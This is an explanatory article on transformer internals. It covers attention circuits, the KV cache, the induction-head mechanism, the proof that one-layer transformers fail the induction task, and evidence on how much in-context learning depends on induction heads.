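# Induction heads, attention circuits and whether a transformer can use the tokens it stores

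## How a transformer stores text and moves it between positions

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most large language models keep only the decoder and use it to predict the next token from all the tokens so far. To write a longer text, the model adds the predicted token to the end and repeats the step.

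Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs from its weights and internal activity. In transformers, much of this work traces how information about one token reaches the position where the model uses it. The best understood case is the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a sequence that has already appeared once in its input. Some researchers have concluded from such findings that a model can hold a token in memory and still be unable to use it. Judging that conclusion requires a fairly exact account of what a transformer stores and how later computation accesses it.

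### One token's path through the model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, describes three models. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and it gives every token a vector of 4,096 numbers. If this model receives the text "Mira keeps her passport in the blue tin. At the airport she opens the blue", the next word should be "tin". Treating each word as one token for simplicity, the model makes that prediction at the last token, the second "blue".

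The model first looks up "blue" in the embedding, a table that holds one learned vector per vocabulary item. Both occurrences of "blue" therefore start with the same vector, which contains nothing specific to Mira's tin. The vector then passes through the 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The MLP expands the vector to 14,336 intermediate numbers, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 4,096.

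Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update from a normalised copy and adds it on. If $x$ is the vector at one position on entering a layer, $h(x)$ the output of head $h$ there and $m$ the MLP, then

$$x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x').$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever layer 3 writes is still there for layer 30 to read, unless a layer in between writes the opposite. The paper reports hints that some neurons and heads clear information this way. The stream has limited space, since its 4,096 numbers must carry everything the layers pass to one another at that position. Each head reads from and writes to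 only a small subspace of the stream.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. This step uses only the vector at the last position. So for the model to predict "tin", information must have moved from the eighth position, where "tin" stands, to the last one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can learn only which words usually follow "blue".

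### Queries, keys and values

Attention does the carrying. Each head has learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn the residual stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into three much shorter vectors (128 numbers each in Llama 3 8B):

- the query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, which sets what position $i$ will match when the head gathers information for it;
- the key $k_i = W_K x_i$, which sets how well position $i$ matches the queries of other positions;
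- the value $v_i = W_V x_i$, the content that the head takes from position $i$ if it reads there.

Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as one formula, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices and $d_k$ standing for the length of a key:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

An attention head computes its output at position $t$ in three steps. First, it scores every position $i$ up to and including $t$ by the scaled dot product of query and key, $s_{ti} = q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}$. Positions after $t$ get a score of minus infinity, so the head can't use later text. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, $a_{ti} = e^{s_{ti}} / \sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{tj}}$. Finally, the head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds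 it to the residual stream at $t$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with the dimension of the query and key vectors, which would push the softmax into a range where its gradients are very small.

Since the weights sum to one, each token's weight depends on the scores of the other tokens. Suppose a head scores "tin" at 4 and two other tokens at 1. "Tin" then gets a weight of 0.91. If a hundred more tokens each score 1, its weight drops to 0.16, even though its key, value and score haven't changed. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads with nothing to match often put their weight on a default token with a small value vector, so they move almost nothing despite the large weight. The researchers therefore multiply the weights by the size of the value vectors before they interpret an attention pattern.

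Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions. The MLP works on "each position separately and identically", as Vaswani and colleagues put it, and so do the embedding, the normalisation and the unembedding. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, likewise identify self-attention as the only operation that makes one token's vector depend on another's. Any information that gets from "tin" to the final "blue" must therefore travel by attention reads. One read may be enough, or a head in layer 5 may copy something from "tin" to a position in between, and a head in layer 12 may copy it onward. A sequence of reads like this is a route, and it must follow the order of the layers. The head in layer 12 can read what layer 5 wrote, but nothing that layer 20 will write.

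This account needs two qualifications. First, when the model generates text, each new token is fed back in as input, so information that reached the output is available again from layer 1. Second, many recent models are not standard transformers. *Minima-KV* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) works with Qwen3.6-27B, in which three out of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers. These layers carry a running state of fixed size along the text and keep no separate record for each token. In such a hybrid, information can also move between positions through the running state, so attention is not the only connection between them.

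### Where a head reads and what it moves

The usual notation hides a useful fact about heads, which Elhage and colleagues brought out by multiplying the matrices together. Leave aside the scaling and the treatment of word order, and write the head's score and output directly in terms of the residual stream:

$$s_{ti} = x_t^\top \underbrace{W_Q^\top W_K}_{W_{QK}} x_i, \qquad h(x)_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, \underbrace{W_O W_V}_{W_{OV}} x_i.$$

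The head is now described by two matrices instead of separate queries, keys and values. $W_{QK}$ belongs to the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from. $W_{OV}$ belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions and how it writes the result. In Llama 3 8B, each would be a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank at most 128, so a head can convey only a small part of the vector it reads. This form is useful for analysis, but running a model in it would waste computation.

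To show that the split is more than notation, Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones with the QK circuits. In a model made only of attention layers, the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the attention weights.

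The split between the QK and OV circuits also predicts a particular kind of mistake, which "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports in one-layer models. After "keep", English allows "in mind" and "at bay". A single head can support both phrases by reading from "keep" when the current word is "in" or "at", and then raising the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit acts only on the source word, "keep", so it writes the same thing whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head must therefore also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

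This account comes from very small models, with at most two layers, no MLPs and no explicit treatment of normalisation. Elhage and colleagues call the missing MLPs a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Any head in a large model can still be divided into the same two circuits, acting on the vectors it receives. Describing those circuits in terms of words alone is harder above the first layer, because earlier heads and MLPs have already changed the vectors. Induction heads depend on composition, in which one head's output affects the query, key or value of a later head.

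### What the KV cache holds

A model that generates text one token at a time needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. These don't change once computed, because later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so serving software stores them in a KV cache. Laus and colleagues distinguish two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it processes one new token per step, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and uses the token's query to read from everything stored. The cache omits old queries because the model doesn't need them again.

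The cache stores keys and values for each token, not a copy of the text. In Llama 3 8B, each token has 256 keys and 256 values, one pair for each of the 8 key-value heads in each of the 32 layers. The model has 32 query heads per layer, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values to save memory. Each key and value is a fixed function of the residual stream at that position and layer. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports recomputing them from the residual stream with zero error in six models. From the second layer up, the entries for "tin" can therefore also contain information that heads in earlier layers moved there from "Mira" or "passport", and the entries for later tokens can contain information about "tin".

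The key in each stored entry serves the query-key (QK) circuit, and the value serves the output-value (OV) circuit. Kozyrev and Maiboroda note that an error in a stored key changes the attention scores and can make the head read from the wrong position, while an error in a stored value changes the content the head retrieves. A damaged key can therefore prevent the head from retrieving a token's value even when that value is intact.

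*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes saved caches as long-term memory for personal assistants. It lists the conditions under which restoring a cache and appending a question gives the same result as reading the whole text again, assuming ideal arithmetic: the model, preceding text and attention mask must be the same, and the position numbers must be continuous. If a model cannot use a token in an intact cache, it could not have used it on a fresh reading either, so the problem is in how the model processes the text.

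The price is memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size in bytes for a text of $s$ tokens as

$$B(s) = 2 \, L \, n_{kv} \, d_h \, s \, w,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $d_h$ the length of a key or value and $w$ the bytes per number. The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. For Llama 3 8B at the usual two bytes per number, one token takes $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072$ bytes, or 128 KiB. A text of 131,072 tokens fills 16 GiB, roughly as much as the model's own weights. The growth is linear, so twice the text needs twice the memory. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Singh calculates 42 GB for a single text of 128,000 tokens.

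Memory demands like these have changed how developers build models. Raschka, in *kv cache calculations*, puts the part of DeepSeek V4-Pro's cache that grows with the whole text at about 9.6 KiB per token. The figure is this low because the model merges groups of 4 or 128 tokens into single entries, so it no longer quite stores one record per token. Mistral Large 4 keeps its full history, but its sparse attention reads only 2,048 tokens at each step, so most stored tokens in a long text go unread at any given step. Operators of existing models can use a blunter method called eviction, which deletes the entries of tokens that seem unimportant.

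### The claim about routes

Eviction often does surprisingly little harm on standard tests, which suggests that much of the cache is redundant. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) think this view treats the cache too much as a passive store. In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, they argue that reasoning "depends on structured cross-layer routes rather than isolated token storage", and they cite the 2021 framework and its sequel on induction heads as having demonstrated this. If so, a model may be unable to use a token whose key-value pair is still in the cache, because the pathways that led to it have gone.

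Test scores don't distinguish between retention, accessibility and utilization. A token is retained, or *stored*, if its keys and values are still in the cache. It is accessible, or *reachable*, if a route leads from them to the place where the model computes the answer. It is utilized, or *used*, if its content changes the answer. A token is *usable* if it is stored and a working route delivers its content in a form that later layers can act on. Whether a token is stored and whether such a route exists are separate questions that need different evidence.

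The 2021 paper traced routes in toy models and used them mainly to explain how the models continue repeated text. This does not establish that such routes carry multi-step reasoning. Evidence for that would require finding the routes in full-size models as they make multi-step inferences, and showing that disabling the routes makes those inferences fail.

Even if routes carry all of a model's reasoning, a route might never fail while its tokens remain stored. In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a weight of zero, so every head in a standard transformer reads at least a trace of every earlier token in its cache. A stored token can therefore be unreachable only in a weaker sense, for example because its share of the attention is too small to matter or because its content arrives too late for the layers that needed it. In eviction experiments, a deletion can look like a route failure because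 some methods delete entries separately for each head. A token can survive in twenty heads and be missing from the one that would have passed it on. If a token counts as stored whenever any head keeps it, this one is still stored, but the failure is an ordinary case of deletion.

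## How an induction head works

In the example about Mira's passport, the second "blue" should lead to "tin" because "tin" followed "blue" the first time. An induction head is an attention head that makes this kind of prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes the pattern as A B … A → B and defines the head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came right after an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head that merely favours phrases common in the training data will fail.

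Theorists often use the same name for the task rather than the component. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, treats the induction head as a function from one string to another. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, give an exact version. For input tokens $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, the correct output at position $i$ is

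$$\tau_i = \sigma_{j+1}, \qquad j = \max\{\,j' < i : \sigma_{j'} = \sigma_i\,\},$$

or a blank symbol if the current token has not occurred before. It is clearer to call this function the induction task and to keep "induction head" for the component.

### How one head affects another

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Take a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2, and ignore MLPs, normalisation and all other heads. At position $i$, the layer 2 head reads the vector $x_i = e_i + u_i$, where $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $u_i$ is whatever the layer 1 head wrote there. If we put this into the formula for the attention score, we get four terms:

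$$s_{ti} = \underbrace{e_t^\top W_{QK}\, e_i}_{\text{tokens only}} + \underbrace{u_t^\top W_{QK}\, e_i}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{e_t^\top W_{QK}\, u_i}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{u_t^\top W_{QK}\, u_i}_{\text{both}}.$$

In Q-composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of the later head's query, at the position that is gathering information. In K-composition, it becomes part of a key, at a position the later head might read from. Both change the attention scores and therefore the attention weights, which determine where the later head reads but not what it copies from each position.

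V-composition leaves the weights alone and changes the content. The later head copies $W_{OV}(e_i + u_i)$ from position $i$, and the $u_i$ part contains material that the earlier head had brought there from other positions. If $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ are the two heads' attention weights, this part of the output at position $t$ is

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_i a^{(2)}_{ti}\, a^{(1)}_{ij}\Big)\, W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, e_j.$$

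The expression has the same form as the output of a single head, with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. It combines two successive moves of information into one longer move. For example, a head that reads from the subject of a clause and a head that reads from the previous clause could together fetch the subject of the previous clause. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a longer move in this way, because the earlier head's output passes through the softmax and only affects how much other information the later head moves.

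Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, which form about half a million pairs in different layers, and each pair is a possible virtual head. But V-composition hardly mattered in the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied. When they froze the model's attention patterns and removed the contribution of all virtual heads at once, the loss (the model's prediction error) changed only slightly. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

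### The mechanism, step by step

Consider the text START A B C A, where START is a special token that opens every text. The correct next token is B.

A layer 2 head could easily find the earlier A, since both copies have the same embedding, but the vector there contains nothing about B because heads can't use later text. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that A's identity therefore has to move forward into B's position before any later token can find B through A. The model must do this even if A is useless for predicting the token after B.

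A previous-token head in layer 1 attends from each position to the one before it and writes the earlier token's identity into a separate subspace of the residual stream. If token B follows token A, the vector at B then encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A.

The induction head in layer 2 computes its keys only from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at B's position represents A. Its query at the last position comes from the current token, which is also A, so the query matches that key and the head attends to B. Its values come from the token's own identity, so the OV circuit copies B and raises B's score in the output. Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as computing each key from the token one place back. Olsson and colleagues add that B's own identity doesn't affect the attention score, though the head's output depends on it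 completely.

If a match scores 6 and the other four positions score 0, the weight on B is $e^6/(e^6+4) \approx 0.99$. If we remove the previous-token head, no key contains A, so all five scores are 0 and the induction head spreads its attention evenly.

| Position | Token | Previous token, as written by the layer 1 head | Score from the last A | Weight | Weight without the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
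| 1 | START | none | 0 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | START | 0 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | A | 6 | 0.990 | 0.2 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

B's value vector is the same in both cases, but the head now takes a fifth of it instead of nearly all of it, and mixes it with equal shares of the other four value vectors. Because A appears twice, the head promotes A, a wrong answer, twice as strongly as B, the right one.

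A model can fail to use a token whose content is intact in the cache because it did not read a different token. B's content needs only one read to get from position 3 to position 5, but that read goes to the right place only because an earlier read carried A from position 2 to position 3. Someone who looked only at the induction head's attention pattern would see it reading from B and might conclude that the earlier A played no part. Elhage and colleagues use this as a warning against taking attention weights at face value.

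The example is limited evidence for the claim about routes. B's weight falls only to 0.2, so some of its content still arrives. The cache isn't fully intact either, because B's layer 2 key has lost the part that represented A. Removing a head also changes the model itself, unlike evicting a token or anything that happens in ordinary use. The example shows how such a failure would work, but not how often one occurs.

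Real heads would probably differ in the details too. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to START by default when nothing matches. A trained induction head that lost its previous-token head might well do the same, and B would then get less than 0.2.

In START A B A D A, the token A has two successors, B and D. The simple head gives each a score of 6 and a weight of about 0.5, but the exact task requires D, the more recent one. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small distance penalty to their formal model of the mechanism to break the tie. Longer sequences also require a higher matching score, because every extra token takes a share of the attention. Among 1,000 non-matching tokens, a single match would need a score of about 11.5 to keep its weight at 0.99.

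*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the same kind of removal in two open language models with about a billion parameters each. Switching off eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B cut accuracy on a synthetic induction test from 4.05% to zero, and switching off nine in OLMo 1B cut it from 1.00% to zero. Removing comparable numbers of randomly chosen heads did not lower accuracy in either model. These results fit the mechanism, but both models' accuracy was so low to begin with that we can't learn much from them about the size of the effect.

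### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, every key comes directly from a token's embedding and its position, so the key at B is the same whether A or something else came before it. The correct next token is B after START A B C A and C after START A C B A. Both texts contain the same tokens, so without information about position, a single layer gives the same output for both.

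Positional information helps only a little. A head can learn to read from two places back, which correctly predicts B after START A B C A, but this fails when A recurs at a different distance. One-layer models learn a cruder form of copying. A head attends to earlier tokens that often follow the current token in the training data, and raises the probability that the model predicts them next.

Elhage and colleagues found one case where a one-layer model comes close to induction. Their tokeniser turns " Ralph", with a space in front, into one token, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". One layer is enough because the token " Ralph" contains both the part to match and the part to predict, which are separate tokens in ordinary induction.

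Sanford and colleagues proved that the limitation is general. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision per number solves the induction task on texts of length $n$, then

$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; c\,n$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The size of the layer must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of a fixed length, and a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

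Their proof turns the transformer into a solution to a communication puzzle. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has an index $i^*$ and must find out the bit $f_{i^*}$, but only Alice may send a message. As she doesn't know which bit Bob needs, she must send at least $k$ bits in total. Now let them write a text together:

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2\, \dots\, e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

Alice fills in the $f$ tokens. Bob fills in the $e$ tokens, setting $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and the rest to 0. The last token is also "?", so the correct induction output there is the token after the earlier "?", which is $f_{i^*}$. Bob can therefore read his answer from the output of any transformer that solves the induction task.

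Alice and Bob can run a one-layer transformer on this text while exchanging very little. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average with one term per token, and each term depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore compute her half of the average alone. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values ($m$ numbers) and their total weight (one number). This takes on the order of $hmp$ bits in total. The message needs at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $n$.

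The argument fails with a second layer because the keys there can depend on neighbouring tokens. A previous-token head can put $e_i$, which only Bob knows, into the key at $f_i$, so Alice can no longer compute her half without him.

The theorem covers very general ways of encoding position, so a clever positional scheme won't avoid its limit. But it only describes how the required $hmp$ grows with the length of the text. One layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes $hmp$ about 2.1 million. The theorem doesn't rule out that a layer this wide could handle a text of a few thousand tokens. The evidence that one-layer models fail at ordinary lengths comes from training them. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in their one-layer models. Xu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models on random text with a vocabulary of 8,000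 tokens. With two layers, the models learned induction perfectly, but with one layer they struggled.

### Giving a single layer the missing piece

If one-layer models fail only because their keys lack the previous token, then supplying it should be enough to fix them. Olsson and colleagues tested this with what they call smeared keys. They replaced each head's key at position $j$ with a blend of that key and the one before it,

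$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The models had 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, and the researchers trained them on about 10 billion tokens.

In START A B C A, the key at B now contains some of A's key, and no earlier head has to put it there. With an equal blend, the query for A would match the earlier A, B, and the last A at half strength. Each would score 3, so B would get a weight of only 0.32. As $\sigma(\alpha)$ approaches 0, each key comes to represent only the preceding token, and the head acts as an induction head.

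Olsson and colleagues tested the change by measuring in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. They compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never gained much on this measure, but one-layer models with smeared keys did. Two-layer models improved earlier in training with smeared keys than without them.

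The modification is so small that the result is hard to explain except by easier access to the previous token. The experiment does not show that large models learn from context mainly through induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also studied that separate question, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this experiment.

Xu and colleagues turned the idea into a practical design that blends the values of neighbouring tokens as well as their keys. They proved that with this design, one layer with one head can compute their formal version of induction exactly, whereas the known construction for an ordinary two-layer model only approximates it. Their one-layer models also learned induction much faster than ordinary two-layer models.

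The researchers also tested narrower vectors. With only 8 numbers per vector, ordinary two-layer models learned induction very poorly, while the modified single layer did better. An ordinary model has to fit the previous token's identity into the residual stream beside the current token's, and 8 numbers leave little room for both. The researchers later trained models of 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters with the new design and reported better language modelling, so having to move A into B's position may noticeably limit ordinary models even at that scale.

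### Evidence from the weights

So far the mechanism is a design that would work. Elhage and colleagues looked for it in the weights of a trained two-layer model without MLPs. They first measured how strongly each layer 2 head could read what each layer 1 head writes. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK}\rVert_F\; \lVert W^{(1)}_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

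where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier head writes to directions that the later head's keys ignore, the product in the numerator is close to zero. Transposing $W^{(2)}_{QK}$ gives the measure for Q-composition, and putting $W^{(2)}_{OV}$ in its place gives the one for V-composition. The researchers subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shape.

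The original diagram showed only K-composition, and only between a single layer 1 head and several layer 2 heads. The layer 1 head attended mostly to the previous token, and the layer 2 heads were the induction heads.

The diagram was wrong, as the researchers later explained in a correction. To save time, their software moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other before taking the Frobenius norm. This preserves the product's trace and nonzero eigenvalues but can change its Frobenius norm. They had accidentally measured how far an induction head's query draws on the same information that the previous-token head moves. An induction head should score highly on that because its query and key both represent the identity of a token. The faulty measure therefore picked out induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

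The corrected diagram shows more composition overall, but the link to the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a layer 1 head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected no other figure.

Even when the measure is computed correctly, a few directions with large weights can dominate it, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) note in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They propose ignoring the size of the weights and comparing only the subspaces that two heads write to and read from. Their score is $\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ are the angles between two subspaces of dimension $m$. It runs from 0 for no overlap to $m$ for identical subspaces.

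Yamagiwa and colleagues applied both the new score and the 2021 measure to a two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads. The new score was high only for the two pairs that joined a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The 2021 measure was high for only one of those pairs, and it was also fairly high for many unrelated pairs. They also found strong links from previous-token heads to induction heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and includes MLPs.

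A strong link shows that one head can read another's output, but not that the later head uses that output to match tokens, so Elhage and colleagues added a test based on eigenvalues. The test uses a table that lists, for every token in the vocabulary, how much attending to it changes the score of every possible next token. An eigenvector of this table is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself. If the multiple (the eigenvalue) is positive, the tokens in the combination broadly raise their own scores, as one would expect from copying. A random table would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

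The same test works for matching. For every pair of tokens, a table lists how much the attention score rises when one is the current token and the other comes just before the source token. If the head matches identical tokens, the table's eigenvalues should also be mostly positive.

All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. The result for matching is more informative because copying is common. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads. Elhage and colleagues considered whether the test was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition. They answered that strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues. That seems right, but the test isn't conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens. The researchers therefore treat the result as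 evidence of copying on average.

Finally, they ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. From the second repetition on, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Ordinary word statistics can't produce this pattern, so the heads' behaviour agrees with the mechanism inferred from the weights.

### How training produces the mechanism

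Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the same structure from the training process. In their task, the input is a list of item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to give that item's label. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs, and read the algorithm from its weights. The layer 1 head attends to the previous position, the layer 2 head matches the current item against what layer 1 retrieved, and the output layer outputs the token that layer 2 found.

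To explain why training ends up there, they simplified the model further. Each layer's output goes into its own section of the vector instead of being added to what is already there. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, gradient descent can change only 19 numbers, however large the model is. Each number sets the strength of one possible connection.

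In their experiments, only three of the 19 grew large:

- $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does;
- $\beta_2$ compares the current item with the item now recorded at each label, which is K-composition;
- $\gamma_3$ copies the label that layer 2 retrieved to the output.

When the researchers fixed the other 16 connections at zero, the induction head formed as before, but slightly faster. This is a stronger result than finding the mechanism in a trained model, because it shows that the three connections are sufficient and that training doesn't need the others even at intermediate stages.

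The three connections always form in reverse order, with the output connection first and the previous-token connection last. Before training, each layer averages over the text. That average includes the right label, so copying some of it to the output already improves predictions. Once the output connection exists, matching in layer 2 also helps, because even an untrained layer 1 puts a small amount of each item into its label's position. Sharpening layer 1 then improves predictions substantially, and the previous-token connection forms quickly. With $N$ pairs in the text, the output connection takes time proportional to $N$ to form, and the complete induction head takes time proportional to $N^2$.

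The proof of these times assumes that all inputs are orthogonal, that only the three numbers can change, and that the question is always about the last pair. Natural text satisfies none of these assumptions. Muşat and colleagues have shown that gradient descent can produce the mechanism on its own in a simplified setting. This makes its appearance in real models less surprising, but it doesn't show what else those models learn alongside it.

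### Real heads use more than the textbook route

A causal test suggests that induction heads learn a good deal more than the simple mechanism. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, studied two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. On tokens after which induction is often useful, feeding the two heads an unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored only the connections that the simple mechanism requires and measured how much of the increase this reversed.

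Each part of the mechanism did moderately well alone. Values built only from the token's own embedding restored 90% of the difference, keys built only from the previous-token head restored 79%, and queries built only from the current token's embedding restored 51%. All three restrictions together restored just 35%. (The percentages aren't true shares and can even be negative or exceed 100.)

The researchers then worked out what was missing. Many layer 1 heads attend partly to the current token, which alters its vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads had learned to use the altered vector. When the researchers accounted for such average effects, the figure rose to 62%. Letting keys and queries draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, presumably because the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. Three layer 1 heads also attend to every copy of the current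 token in the text. All copies have the same embedding, so this is equivalent to attending to the current token alone, and treating it that way raised the figure to 86%.

The textbook mechanism is therefore part of what these heads do, but it describes the whole poorly, even in a two-layer model. In the thought experiment with START A B C A, removing the previous-token head would weaken the match without reducing its score to zero if a second layer 1 head also carries A into B's position, as the corrected 2021 diagram suggests for some heads.

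Some models can perform induction without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of an alternative based on Q-composition, which they call pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each token's vector, so heads can copy positions as well as words. In START A B C A, an earlier head at the last position attends to the first A and copies its position, 2. The induction head shifts this to 3 in its query, attends to position 3 and reads the token there, B. B's key needs to contain B's position but nothing about A. In such a model, removing the previous-token heads could leave induction intact, while removing the head that finds earlier copies would break it. Llama models can't use this mechanism in the same form, because their rotary encoding applies positions inside the attention computation and never adds them to the residual stream.

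Q-composition has a different role in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks and can read text on both sides of them. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) analyses induction in these models by splitting the attention score from a blank into query and key parts, much like the four-term formula above. Every blank starts with the same embedding, so it has no identity to match. Its query can pick out the right passage by content only if an earlier head has copied a neighbouring word into the blank.

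## How much in-context learning depends on induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. Later experiments seem to contradict this, but partly because two different measurements have the same name.

### Two measurements called in-context learning

To test smeared keys, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss early and late in a text. With $L_k$ for the average loss at the $k$-th token, their score is

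$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

The loss at a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If $D$ is 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, because $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) calls $D$ the token-loss difference.

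Most researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot accuracy, which is the share of new cases a model gets right when the prompt contains several worked examples of the task. In "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:", the answer is "small". A simple induction head does badly here because it promotes the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The current token is the colon, so the head promotes "cold", "short" and "late", which are all wrong. If the task is to label reviews as positive or negative, the same behaviour at least makes the model more likely to answer with one of those labels.

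Olsson and colleagues knew about both measurements and chose the token-loss difference, $D$, because it is more general, accepting that it doesn't isolate any particular ability. One of their findings suggests that it is a poor guide to few-shot skill. After the early part of training, $D$ was about 0.4 nats in almost every model they tested, from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens and then improve about as much as small ones, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels that advantage.

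### The case made in 2022

The study covered 34 models, with snapshots from throughout their training. In models with more than one layer, $D$ rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The change was visible as a bump in the training loss, which otherwise fell smoothly. For the large models, this window came in the first 1–2% of training.

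Individual predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence is correlational, and anything else that formed during the same part of training would fit the curves equally well. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order. The timing is less precise for the larger models, which had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, taken at intervals that doubled each time.

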